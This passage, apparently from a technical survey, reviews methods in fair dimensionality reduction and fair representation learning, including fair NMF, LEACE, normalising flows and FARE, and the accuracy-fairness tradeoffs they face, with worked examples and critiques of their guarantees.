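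The heart-disease records were divided into men and women, with 201 patients in the larger group and 96 in the smaller. With one to five topics, ordinary NMF had similar errors for both groups. But the smaller group would have had a slightly lower error with its own topics, so by the measure above it was losing more. The fairer version made the losses similar, which raised the error for some patients and moved the groups' errors apart. Kassab and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may no longer seem fairer in medical uses.

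Their clearest success was with text rather than data about people. Of 1,500 messages from online newsgroups on six subjects, only 78 were advertisements for things on sale. The advertisements had the lowest error of the six subjects when each subject had its own topics, but the highest when all six shared the same topics. The fairer version made the six losses very similar.

### Archetypal analysis

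Archetypal analysis describes each record as a mixture of a few extreme patterns, called archetypes, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The archetypes are mixtures of real records. In a table of body measurements, one archetype might describe a very tall, thin person and another a short, broad person.

Alcacer and Epifanio (2025), in *Incorporating Fairness Constraints into Archetypal Analysis*, want to make it harder to infer a person's group from these weights. With $s_{ik}$ for person $i$'s weight on archetype $k$, $z_i$ equal to 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and $\bar z$ for the average of $z_i$, they add to the reconstruction error the penalty

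$$\lambda\sum_k\Bigl(\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)\,s_{ik}\Bigr)^2 .$$

The inner sum is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average weights on archetype $k$, so the penalty is zero when these averages are equal. The penalty does not depend on how accurately the mixtures describe either group. Alcacer and Epifanio leave balancing reconstruction error to future work.

Equal averages do not always hide group membership either. Suppose everyone in group A is an even mixture of two archetypes, while half of group B matches the first archetype exactly and half matches the second. Both groups have an average weight of 0.5 on each archetype, but each person's weights still reveal their group.

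The penalty may also make reconstruction less equal. It pulls on each person's weights in proportion to $z_i-\bar z$. If one group makes up 20% of the data, the size of this difference is 0.8 for its members and 0.2 for everyone else, so the penalty pulls the minority's weights four times as hard. If the archetypes stay fixed and no weight reaches zero, the extra squared error grows with the square of this pull, so it would be 16 times as large for a member of the minority as for a comparable member of the majority.

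Alcacer and Epifanio tested the method on US Army body measurements with four archetypes. Ordinary archetypal analysis separated men and women clearly, while the fair version separated them much less and explained slightly less of the variance. They report explained variance for men and women combined, so these results do not show whether the loss fell mainly on one sex.

### Choosing original columns

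Each PCA component combines all the columns, so computing even one requires every measurement. Column subset selection instead keeps a few of the original columns and reconstructs the others from them. The result is easier to interpret, and analysts no longer have to collect the other columns. *Fair Column Subset Selection* (Matakos, Ordozgoiti and Thejaswi, 2023) gives the example of medical researchers who want a short list of genes to represent a large genetic data set. If the list describes men better than women, a drug developed from it may work less well for women.

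Their version chooses $k$ columns to minimise the larger of two ratios, one for each group. Each ratio is the group's reconstruction error divided by the lowest error possible for that group with any $k$ dimensions, so 1 is the best possible value. The groups share the chosen columns, but each has its own formula for reconstructing the rest. Reconstructing the dropped columns for a new person therefore requires a group label, which separate projections also require.

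Sometimes no set of $k$ columns works well for both groups. Suppose two groups vary in different columns, each with one column of variance 100 and another of variance 1. For either group alone, its high-variance column is as good as any single dimension. But keeping only that column captures none of the other group's variance, and the other group's ratio is about 10. Keeping both high-variance columns brings both ratios down to 1. In such cases, a good result for both groups requires $2k$ columns.

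Matakos and colleagues therefore look for a guarantee that allows extra columns. A column's leverage score for a group measures how much the column contributes to that group's $k$ leading directions, and each group's scores add up to $k$. If the chosen columns' scores for a group add up to at least $k-\tfrac12$, the group's ratio is at most $\sqrt2$. For one group, taking the highest-scoring columns until they reach this threshold gives the smallest possible set, but finding the smallest set that reaches it for both of two groups is NP-hard.

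Their algorithm adds columns in order of their combined scores until one group reaches the threshold, then adds the highest-scoring remaining columns for the other group. If the smallest possible set has $c$ columns, the algorithm uses at most about $1.5c$. Choosing columns for each group separately could take twice the minimum.

In practice, the algorithm with the guarantee can keep almost every column. It kept 89 of 104 columns in data about US communities, where the target was ten dimensions, and 53 of 63 in German credit records. Matakos and colleagues therefore also tested methods that return exactly $k$ columns but have no such guarantee. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds whichever column most reduces the worse ratio, did best in most cases. With ten columns on the communities data, its worse ratio was 1.17, compared with 1.47 for the best of 100 random choices. The greedy method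 did not finish within 24 hours on the largest data set, which had 1,247 columns.

They also searched every possible subset of columns on three small data sets to find exactly how much the fairness requirement increased the overall error. In most cases, the error was about the same with or without it. The clearest exception was a set of heart-disease records with five columns kept.

For more than two groups, Song and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that selects on the order of $k\log k$ columns. It runs their low-rank approximation algorithm, then samples columns from the result according to leverage scores. The worst group's raw error can exceed the best possible by a factor on the order of $k(\log\log k)(\log d)$, where $d$ is the number of columns. Their main theorem gives only this factor, but its supporting lemma has an additional factor of $\ell^{c}2^{1/c}$, where $\ell$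 is the number of groups and $c$ is a setting between 0 and 1. For five groups, the additional factor is about 8 at the best setting of $c$. Their experiments do not cover column selection, so it is unclear how far actual errors fall below this limit.

### Autoencoders

All the methods so far reconstruct records by adding up a fixed set of patterns or columns. One way to make such a method nonlinear is to use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are. Alcacer and Epifanio do this for archetypes. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (De-Diego, Perez Suay and colleagues, 2025) does it for partial least squares, which chooses components that help predict an outcome.

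Autoencoders are even more flexible, and the min-max objective applies to them directly because they have a reconstruction error. A designer can train one network for everyone and keep raising the weight of whichever group has the largest loss. But training may stop at a poor local optimum. Finding a group's own lowest error requires training another network on that group alone, and, as with NMF, that training may not reach the lowest error either.

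A small group may also benefit from sharing a network with other groups. A network trained on many faces can learn general features, such as edges and shading, that it might not learn from a few hundred photographs of one group. The shared network could then have a lower error on new photographs of the small group than a network trained on that group alone.

### Maps that preserve neighbours

Researchers often use t-SNE and UMAP to draw a data set with hundreds of columns as a two-dimensional map. These methods try to keep similar records close together, but they do not reconstruct the original columns or preserve distances in general. For example, moving two separate clusters twice as far apart may hardly affect the quality of the map, because each record keeps the same near neighbours.

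Error therefore needs a new definition. *Neighbor Retrieval Visualizer* (NeRV), a related method, starts by giving each pair of records a probability,

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/\sigma_i^2)},$$

which is the chance of picking record $j$ as a neighbour of record $i$. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly this chance falls with distance. The same formula applied to positions on the map gives $q_{ij}$. The error for record $i$ is then

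$$\lambda\sum_j p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}+(1-\lambda)\sum_j q_{ij}\log\frac{q_{ij}}{p_{ij}}.$$

The sum weighted by $\lambda$ is large when the map misses true neighbours, and the other sum is large when the map shows false ones. Suppose a person has two close neighbours, each with a probability of 0.49, and a distant one with 0.02. If the map moves one of the close neighbours away and the probabilities become 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02, the sum for misses is 1.57 and the sum for false neighbours is 0.62. Basic t-SNE uses only the sum for misses.

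An auditor could average either error over the members of each group to see whose neighbourhoods the map distorts most. *Fair Neighbor Embedding* (Peltonen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) instead presents Fair-NeRV, a method that tries to prevent a reader from guessing someone's group from their position on the map. For each record, it compares the mix of groups among its neighbours on the map with a target based on the mix in the whole data set, and adds the difference to the error it minimises. It also reduces the penalties for missing a neighbour from the same group and for showing a false neighbour from another group.

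This could distort a minority's neighbourhoods more. Suppose one group makes up 10% of the data, everyone's true neighbours belong to their own group, and each neighbourhood in the map should match the overall mix. A minority member would then have to lose 90% of their true neighbours from their neighbourhood in the map, but a majority member only 10%.

Peltonen and colleagues tested their method on one simulated and five real data sets, using maps of at most 500 records. They looked for the smallest neighbourhood size at which a reader could no longer predict group membership much better than chance. They then used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how well neighbourhoods of that size predicted clusters in the original data. The table gives the neighbourhood size followed by the F1 score. Conditional t-SNE is an earlier method for removing known structure from a map.

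| Data set | Group attribute | t-SNE | Conditional t-SNE | Fair-NeRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Sex | 347; 0.23 | 153; 0.38 | 17; 0.78 |
| German credit | Age | 361; 0.21 | 210; 0.23 | 28; 0.66 |
| Law school | Race | 122; 0.47 | 135; 0.44 | 10; 0.83 |

Fair-NeRV mixed the groups at a much finer scale. The F1 scores are harder to compare because neighbourhood size differs between methods. On the census data, the t-SNE score comes from neighbourhoods of 347 records, more than two-thirds of the map. Almost any method would predict clusters poorly from neighbourhoods that large, so the low score does not mean that t-SNE preserved close neighbours badly. The scores are also not broken down by group, so they do not show whose neighbours Fair-NeRV moved apart. Peltonen and colleagues recommend using its maps alongside ordinary ones, so that analysts can see both the patterns related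 to group membership and those that remain without it.

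## Methods that remove group information from a representation

A representation can hide a person's group in two senses. Let $Z$ be the representation, $A$ the group and $Y$ the outcome that a later model tries to predict, such as whether an applicant repays a loan. Marginal invariance is removal in the strict sense: $Z$ is independent of $A$. Class-conditional invariance means that $Z$ is independent of $A$ among people with the same outcome, so the representation reveals nothing about the group beyond what the outcome already reveals. The names come from Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*

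### What each kind of independence guarantees

Suppose a later model uses only $Z$, and let $h(z)$ be the probability that it makes a positive prediction for someone with representation $z$. Under marginal invariance,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)=\sum_z h(z)\,P(Z=z\mid A=a)=\sum_z h(z)\,P(Z=z).$$

The result is the same for every group, so demographic parity holds. Under class-conditional invariance,

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=a)=\sum_z h(z)\,P(Z=z\mid Y=y,A=a)=\sum_z h(z)\,P(Z=z\mid Y=y),$$

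so equalised odds holds. For continuous representations, integrals replace the sums. Both proofs fail if the model also uses the group itself, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group.

Under marginal invariance, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their outcome rates. If 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay a loan, the error rates add up to at least 30 percentage points, and all the errors may fall on one group. A lender who approves exactly the 80% of the first group who would repay must also approve 80% of the second, so at least 30% of the second group would be approved and not repay.

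Class-conditional invariance allows approval rates to differ between groups, so it does not rule out perfect prediction. But people with the same outcome can differ in ways that matter. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. If the groups' representations must match among sick patients, then patients whose disease differs in severity get the same representation.

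### Attribute-removing PCA

A linear projection of a given rank often cannot achieve full independence. Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*, therefore require only that no linear function of the projected data correlates with the group. This holds exactly when the groups have the same average after projection, which leads to a short algorithm:

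1. Subtract one group's average row from the other's.
2. Discard the direction of this difference and keep all the directions perpendicular to it.
3. Run ordinary PCA on what remains.

The algorithm takes about as long as ordinary PCA. With $m$ groups, it discards up to $m-1$ directions. It can handle several attributes at once. For example, hiding both sex (two categories) and ethnicity (five categories) discards at most five directions. A designer who wants equal true-positive rates instead of demographic parity can apply the procedure only to people with a positive outcome.

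If each group's representations follow a multivariate normal distribution and the groups share a covariance matrix, equal group means make the representation independent of group, because the mean and covariance matrix fully determine a normal distribution. If the covariance matrices differ, the difference in spread can still reveal the group.

A second version therefore tries to match the covariance matrices too. An exact match may be impossible, as *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (2023) also notes. For example, no projection can make the matrices equal if one group varies more than the other in every direction. Kleindessner and colleagues therefore use an approximation. After removing the difference in averages, they keep only the directions in which the two covariance matrices differ least and run PCA within that set. The number of directions kept is often half or 85% of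 the number of columns. Keeping fewer hides the group better but leaves less variance for PCA to capture.

A kernel version of the method can also remove some nonlinear differences. It uses a table of similarities between every pair of people, so its running time grows with the cube of the number of people. For 10,000 people, the table has 100 million entries.

Earlier methods had similar aims but needed more computation. Olfat and Aswani used semidefinite programming to limit the differences between the groups' averages and covariance matrices. Lee and colleagues (2022) tried to match the groups' entire distributions by searching iteratively over possible projections. With 100 columns and a rank of 5, the semidefinite method took more than 2,000 seconds and Lee and colleagues' method took about 1.3 seconds. No version of Kleindessner and colleagues' method took more than half a second, even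 with 800 columns.

### Keeping what a later model needs

PCA keeps directions with high variance, but a low-variance direction may be the one that predicts the outcome. De-Diego and colleagues address this by choosing each direction $w$ to maximise

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Xw,Y)^2-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(Xw,A)^2,$$

where $Xw$ is the data projected onto $w$ and $\eta$ is a penalty that the designer sets. The projected data therefore covary strongly with the outcome and only weakly with the group. Because this is a penalty and not a strict requirement, some correlation with the group can remain.

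Kleindessner and colleagues propose a different compromise, storing the attribute-removing components next to the ordinary ones and multiplying the ordinary ones by a small number $\lambda$. Many training methods discourage large weights, so a model trained with one of them makes little use of the shrunken components. But this offers no protection against users who want the group information, because they can recover it by dividing by $\lambda$.

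### Least-squares concept erasure

Designers often want to remove group information from an existing embedding while changing it as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for the linear map plus a constant that equalises the group averages with the smallest mean squared change to the embedding. The method first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. It then removes the directions that correlate with the group and reverses the rescaling.

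With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula reduces to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\hat g(x)}{\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\sigma}\,\sigma,\qquad \hat g(x)=\sigma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\bar x),$$

where $\sigma$ lists each column's covariance with the group label and $\bar x$ is the average record. The number $\hat g(x)$ is the best linear guess at the person's group label, measured from its average. LEACE subtracts a multiple of $\sigma$ in proportion to this guess.

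The paper illustrates the formula with four equally common records. The first column is 1 or −1 regardless of group, and the second equals the first plus 1 in group 1 and the first minus 1 in group 0. The groups' averages differ only in the second column, so attribute-removing PCA keeps the first column and drops the second. LEACE instead replaces the second column with a copy of the first.

| Group | Original record | Rebuilt after attribute-removing PCA | After LEACE |
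|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

With the groups coded as 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is (0, 0.5) and the denominator is 0.25. For the record (1, 2), $\hat g$ is 0.5, so LEACE subtracts (0, 1). Both methods hide the group completely here, but the average squared change is 2 with PCA and 1 with LEACE.

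Both results still contain the same information, the value of the first column, so a new model could learn equally well from either. The smaller change matters more when an existing model has to use the altered embedding without retraining, because the embedding stays closer to those the model was trained on.

An older technique trains a linear classifier to predict the group, removes the direction it used, and repeats until new classifiers fail. This can remove far more dimensions than necessary. In a test on BERT, a language model, 20 rounds meant to erase information about 18 parts of speech removed 360 dimensions, whereas LEACE removed 17.

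### What linear removal guarantees

When the groups have the same average representation, no linear predictor of the group can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss. *LEACE* calls this property linear guardedness and proves that it holds only when the averages are equal. The property is also equivalent to every linear score having the same average in both groups.

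Equal average scores do not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose that after removal, half of one group scores −1 and half scores 1, while half of another group scores −3 and half scores 3. Both groups average zero, but a lender that approves everyone scoring above 2 would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second. *LEACE* describes its result as "statistical parity" for linear classifiers, but its proof covers only their average scores.

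The same cut-off can help someone guess the group. If the groups are equally large, guessing the second group for scores above 2 and the first for all others is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression would miss this rule because it minimizes a convex loss instead of the share of wrong guesses, which is not convex. Squaring the score would identify everyone's group.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear attacker without damaging the data, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. Kernel methods remove some nonlinear information, but earlier work found that an attacker using a different kernel can often still recover it.

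Even the linear guarantee applies only to the data used to fit the method. On new people, the groups' averages will differ slightly because of sampling error. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the remaining squared difference grows with the number of columns and shrinks with the number of people in the fitting data. Embeddings with more columns therefore need larger fitting samples to keep this difference small.

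### Removing group information within each outcome

LEACE equalises the groups' overall averages, which can conflict with equalising their averages within each outcome. Suppose again that 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay, and that a linear score averages 1 for people who would repay and 0 for people who would default, in both groups. The overall averages are then 0.8 and 0.5. After LEACE removes this gap, any linear score that still separates repayers from defaulters on average must have different averages for the two groups among people with the same outcome.

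He and colleagues prove this conflict for every linear score whenever the outcome and the group are associated. They study it in 19,237 chest X-rays, where the outcome is a collapsed lung and the group is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment rather than a demographic attribute. Of the images with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. If patients with the same diagnosis have the same average score with or without a tube, then the overall averages for patients with and without tubes must differ by 77% of the gap between the two diagnoses' average scores.

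Task-Conditional LEACE removes the directions that correlate with the group within each outcome, which is at most two directions for two groups and two outcomes. Fitting it requires labels for both the group and the outcome, but applying it to a new record requires neither. It recovered most of the accuracy that linear diagnostic models lost under LEACE. However, the groups' overall averages still differ, so someone can infer group membership from the embedding to the extent that the outcome predicts group membership.

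An alternative, SPLINCE, equalises the groups' overall averages while preserving each column's covariance with the outcome, but preserving that covariance leaves group differences within at least one outcome.

### Prototypes

The remaining methods learn a nonlinear encoder instead of calculating a projection. The earliest, the prototype model of Zemel and colleagues, turns each record into a list of probabilities, one per prototype.

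The data owner could use each person's probabilities to draw one prototype at random and release only the draw. If the groups' average probabilities are equal, the draw is independent of the group. But releasing the probabilities themselves can reveal the group even when the averages match, for the same reason that the weights in fair archetypal analysis can. The averages may also still differ after training, which penalizes the difference but doesn't force it to zero.

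### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder assigns each record a bell curve of possible codes, draws one code from it, and trains a decoder to rebuild the record. Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, adapt a version by Louizos and colleagues (2016) that gives the group label to both the encoder and the decoder. It maximises

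$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(X\mid Z,A)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(Z\mid X,A)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\bigr).$$

The expectation is high when the decoder rebuilds the record $X$ well. The KL divergence measures how far the person's bell curve, $q$, is from the standard one, so subtracting it pulls everyone's codes towards the same distribution.

The decoder already has the group label, so the encoder does not need to store it in the code, but the formula does not prevent it from doing so. If the KL divergence were zero for every person, everyone would have the same distribution of codes and the codes would be useless. Useful codes therefore have to differ between people, and those differences can still correlate with group.

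Louizos and colleagues add a penalty for differences between the groups' code distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(z_0,z_0')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z_1,z_1')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_0,z_1).$$

$k$ measures the similarity of two codes, $z_0$ and $z_0'$ are random codes from group 0, and $z_1$ and $z_1'$ are random codes from group 1. If the codes of both groups have the same distribution, codes from different groups are as similar on average as codes from the same group, and the penalty is zero. With a suitable $k$, the penalty is zero only when the distributions match. Training estimates the penalty from limited samples and trades it off against reconstruction, so some differences between the groups can remain.

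Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025), in *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, object that variational autoencoders prioritise reconstruction over fairness and prediction, and that training the decoder takes a lot of computation. Their method has no decoder. It rewards dependence between the code and the outcome and penalises dependence between the code and the group, measuring both by distance covariance. This measure is zero only when two quantities are independent, so it can detect nonlinear relationships that ordinary covariance misses. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the balance between the reward and the penalty. If the outcome and group are associated, no value of $\alpha$ can keep all the information that predicts the outcome while removing all information about the group.

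### Adversarial encoders

Adversarial training trains an encoder $f$ and a predictor $h$ against an adversary $g$ that tries to guess the group from the code. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, write the objective as

$$\min_{f,h}\;\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{\text{pred}}(f,h)-\gamma L_{\text{adv}}(f,g)\bigr],$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the error in predicting the outcome, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error and $\gamma$ sets how much hiding the group matters. The adversary reduces its own error while the encoder tries to increase it.

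Training may not find a perfect encoder even when one exists. In one simulation, group 0 clusters around the points (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The outcome is positive when both coordinates have the same sign. Reversing both signs for group 1 makes the groups' distributions identical and still allows almost perfect prediction. But over 100 runs, adversarial training was unstable and rarely hid group membership fully.

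An encoder trained against one type of adversary may still leave group information that another type of model can recover. On US census records, the type of adversary used in training identified the group with only 50% accuracy, but a different attack recovered it 85% of the time. High adversary error can also be misleading, because if a classifier always picks the wrong one of two groups, reversing its predictions always gives the right one.

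### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a neural network that can run backwards, so each code it produces corresponds to exactly one input. Balunović and colleagues train one flow for each group to try to give both groups the same distribution of codes. For example, suppose a score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in group 0, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in group 1. Leaving group 0's scores unchanged and converting each group 1 score $x$ to $(x-5)/2$ makes the distributions identical.

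Because the flow is reversible, anyone who knows a person's group can recover the original score exactly. But the same code represents different scores in different groups. A code of 1 represents a score of 1 in group 0 and 7 in group 1, so a lender using these codes would treat applicants with those two scores alike. With more columns, there are many ways to match people across groups, and some pair people with different outcomes. The training loss therefore combines the distance between the code distributions with the error in predicting the outcome.

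Because the mapping is reversible, the designer can also calculate how common each code is in each group, if the distribution of the original data is known. The best possible adversary guesses whichever group makes the code more likely. If $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions that any classifier could produce from the codes, no adversary can guess the group with a balanced accuracy above $(1+\Delta)/2$. For $\Delta=0.2$, the limit is 60%.

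That limit is only as reliable as the estimates of the data distributions. Balunović and colleagues can correct the limit if the error in those estimates is known, but they acknowledge that the error is often impractical to calculate. On the census records, their limit was 61.12%, and the adversary they tested reached 59.56%. Estimating the distribution of high-dimensional data, such as images, is much harder.

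These flows, like the variational autoencoder above, need a group label for every new person, whereas attribute-removing PCA and LEACE need group labels only for fitting.

### Certificates for every later classifier

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree to divide people into a limited number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same code. The data owner can therefore count the members of each group in each cell instead of estimating a complicated distribution.

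Suppose three cells contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group 0, and 40%, 35% and 25% of group 1. The largest possible gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points, which a lender would produce by approving only the first cell. In general, the largest gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' shares, here half of 10 + 5 + 5. Because these shares come from a sample, FARE uses confidence limits to calculate a somewhat larger number that, with a chosen probability, the true gap will not exceed.

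This certificate applies to any classifier that uses only the codes, including one built to discriminate. It requires no assumption about the shape of the data distribution. However, the codes lose detail, so a later model cannot distinguish between people in the same cell.

Luo and colleagues let the user choose the largest acceptable gap, $\varepsilon$, and the acceptable risk of failure, $\delta$, in advance. Their algorithm fits a representation on one part of the data and tests it on another. The test uses mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the representation and the group are independent. A low enough value rules out any gap above $\varepsilon$. Mutual information is too hard to calculate here, so the test computes an upper bound on it.

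If the representation fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of trying another one on the same test data, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck. The guarantee is that, across repeated samples, the whole procedure returns a representation that breaks the limit in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs. In their experiments, Luo and colleagues set the confidence limit with Student's t-test, which assumes roughly normal estimates, so the guarantee there is approximate.

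Both methods certify demographic parity, though FARE can also certify equalised odds if the data owner repeats the calculation within each outcome. The certificates apply only to the population that supplied the data. Suppose a code is positive for 80% of people who would repay and 20% of people who would default, in both groups, and half of each group would repay. The code is positive for 50% of each group. If the repayment rate in one group later rises to 70%, its share of positive codes rises to 62% and marginal invariance no longer holds. Class-conditional invariance still holds, because people with the same outcome are equally likely to have a positive code in either group.

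## Whether removing group information evens out error

If a representation contains no information about group membership, decisions based on it alone have the same rate of positive predictions in every group. Those decisions can still be more accurate for one group than for another. When outcome rates differ between groups, removing all group information causes errors that a good model could otherwise avoid. Many removal methods also leave much of the group information in place.

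### Recovering the group from the representation

A recovery test can miss group information if the classifiers that try to guess the group are too weak. Cerrato and colleagues made the test harder with automated machine learning, software that tries many kinds of model and keeps the best one. They applied eight removal methods to six data sets, using 15 random splits of each and raising the weight on hiding the group from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In total they fitted about 225,000 models and made another 110,000 automated fits to try to recover the group.

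With four of the methods, the automated software did little better than guessing once the weight was high. These methods either add randomness to the codes or round them to a few values. One rounds without adding randomness, so rounding alone seems to be enough. With the other four, which included adversarial training, a normalising flow and the prototype model of Zemel and colleagues, the software did much better than guessing at many or all settings.

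Some of these representations produced fairly equal decisions even though they still revealed the group. On the COMPAS criminal-justice records, for example, a classifier trained with the adversarial method had similar rates of positive predictions in both groups. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a classifier can look fair because it is weak. If group and outcome are correlated, a model that predicts the outcome badly will also differ less between groups in its predictions. Equal decisions from one classifier therefore don't show that the representation no longer contains group information.

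Parikh and colleagues had similar trouble with chest X-rays. They report AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In a model trained to detect edema (fluid in the lungs), a classifier could predict the patient's sex from the representation with an AUROC of 0.96. LEACE, which protects only against linear classifiers, left that figure unchanged. When they combined LEACE with random nonlinear features, linear classifiers did little better than guessing, but nonlinear ones still reached 0.83 to 0.91. Another method, Obliviator, lowered the AUROC for sex to about 0.5, but it also lowered the AUROC for edema from 0.84 to about 0.75. These were exploratory tests with one training run per setting.

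### An argument that neural networks keep everything

Cerrato and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for their results. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, each code corresponds to exactly one record, so the code keeps all the information about the group that was in the record. They apply this argument to deterministic networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, which never give the same output for two different inputs. The argument does not cover networks that add randomness or round their codes. It also does not cover networks with the common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, but in the experiments a ReLU version of the adversarial method did not remove the information consistently either.

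The proof needs one more condition, because a layer also multiplies its inputs by weights. If a weight is exactly zero, the layer can drop a column and give two different records the same code. The earlier LEACE example similarly hid the group completely with a deterministic linear map. Exact removal is therefore possible, but for a finite data set almost any choice of weights gives different records different codes, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one of the exceptions.

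The argument also does not account for how hard the information is to recover. If everyone in one group has the code 0.500001 and everyone in the other has 0.500002, the codes identify the group perfectly, but rounding them to three decimal places erases the difference. The recovery tests are the better guide to what someone could learn in practice.

### Tasks other than the one used in training

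Zemel and colleagues wanted one representation to serve many different classifiers. Yet most methods keep the information that predicts one known outcome, and researchers then test them on that same outcome. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, point out that such a test cannot distinguish a rich representation from a single yes-or-no prediction. If the only task is predicting income, storing just the predicted income category would do as well.

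Their benchmark, TransFair, adds four new tasks to each of two data sets. The first has 183,896 census records, grouped by sex. Its training task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000, and its new tasks also concern earnings and employment. The second has 218,415 hospital records, with patients divided at age 60. Its training task is to predict whether a patient scores above zero on an index of other illnesses. Pouget and colleagues ordered the new tasks by how often their answers match those of the training task, from 86.3% down to 54.5% on the census data and from 70.3% down to 50% on the hospital data.

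All five tested methods did reasonably well on closely related tasks and much worse on weakly related ones. On some hospital tasks, classifiers using the supposedly fair representations had larger demographic-parity gaps than classifiers trained on the original records.

Complete removal would have prevented this, because it guarantees demographic parity for every task. Some information about age must therefore have survived. A representation that keeps some information about age can widen the gap between groups by losing other information a task needs. Suppose 30% of younger patients and 60% of older ones have a condition. A model with access to their symptoms could predict it accurately, and the share of patients predicted to have it would differ between the groups by about 30 percentage points. If the representation has lost the symptoms but kept age, the most accurate rule is to predict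 the condition for every older patient and no younger one, and the gap becomes 100 points.

When Pouget and colleagues trained FARE, the decision-tree method, directly on each new task, it achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and demographic parity, so the tasks themselves were not impossible. They also tried training it to reconstruct the original records instead of predicting an outcome. This helped considerably on weakly related tasks but reduced performance on closely related ones. They let this version use up to 12,800 cells, but FARE's certificate generally cannot be calculated above 200. The same change improved two other methods only slightly.

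### Why the two error rates must add up

Even complete removal has a cost when outcome rates differ. Suppose a lender approves a share $q$ of each group, as demographic parity requires, and a share $\pi_a$ of group $a$ would repay. If $q$ is larger than $\pi_a$, the lender must approve at least $q-\pi_a$ of the group who would default. If $q$ is smaller, the lender must reject at least $\pi_a-q$ who would repay. Either way, the group's error rate $e_a$ is at least $|\pi_a-q|$, and adding the two groups gives

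$$e_0+e_1\;\ge\;|\pi_0-q|+|q-\pi_1|\;\ge\;|\pi_0-\pi_1|.$$

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this limit and shows that some cases reach it exactly. The limit holds for any model and any amount of data. At least one group must have an error rate of half the difference or more.

The limit does not determine which group has the errors. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B would repay, and A makes up 90% of applicants. The lowest possible error rates are:

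| Share approved in both groups | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 4% |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% | 36% |

A lender who wants the lowest overall error would approve 60% of each group, so every error would be in the minority group. The overall error rate of 4% would not show this, as Zhao and Gordon warn.

Removing only some of the group information weakens the limit. If the approval rates may differ by $d$, the two error rates must add up to at least $|\pi_0-\pi_1|-d$. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses another possible goal, accuracy parity, which requires the same overall error rate in each group. Unlike demographic parity, accuracy parity allows a perfect predictor even when outcome rates differ.

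Zhao and Gordon also prove that removing group information brings the groups' error rates close together if the best rule for predicting the outcome is nearly the same in both groups. However, if the codes have the same distribution in both groups and each code predicts nearly the same chance of repayment in both, the groups' repayment rates must also be close. The result therefore offers little reassurance when repayment rates are far apart.

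Nor can a designer get around the problem by demanding both kinds of invariance. Under class-conditional invariance, the codes of people with a given outcome have the same distribution in each group, $p(z\mid Y=y)$. Marginal invariance then requires the mixture $\pi_a\,p(z\mid Y=1)+(1-\pi_a)\,p(z\mid Y=0)$ to be the same for both groups, so

$$(\pi_0-\pi_1)\,\bigl[p(z\mid Y=1)-p(z\mid Y=0)\bigr]=0.$$

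If the outcome rates differ, the expression in square brackets must be zero for every code. People who would repay and people who would default then have the same distribution of codes, so the representation is useless for telling them apart. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) states this result.

### Results on tabular data

Parikh and colleagues measured these effects in 1,800 runs on five tabular data sets. They tested four levels of difference in outcome rates between groups and removed group information with several strengths. They compared ordinary models with normalising flows trained for each kind of invariance. The table below shows their results after they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower outcome rate. In Adult, a set of US census records, this reduced the share of women with a high income from 11% to 6%, while the share of men stayed at 31%. The equalised-odds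 gap measures how far the groups' true-positive and false-positive rates differ.

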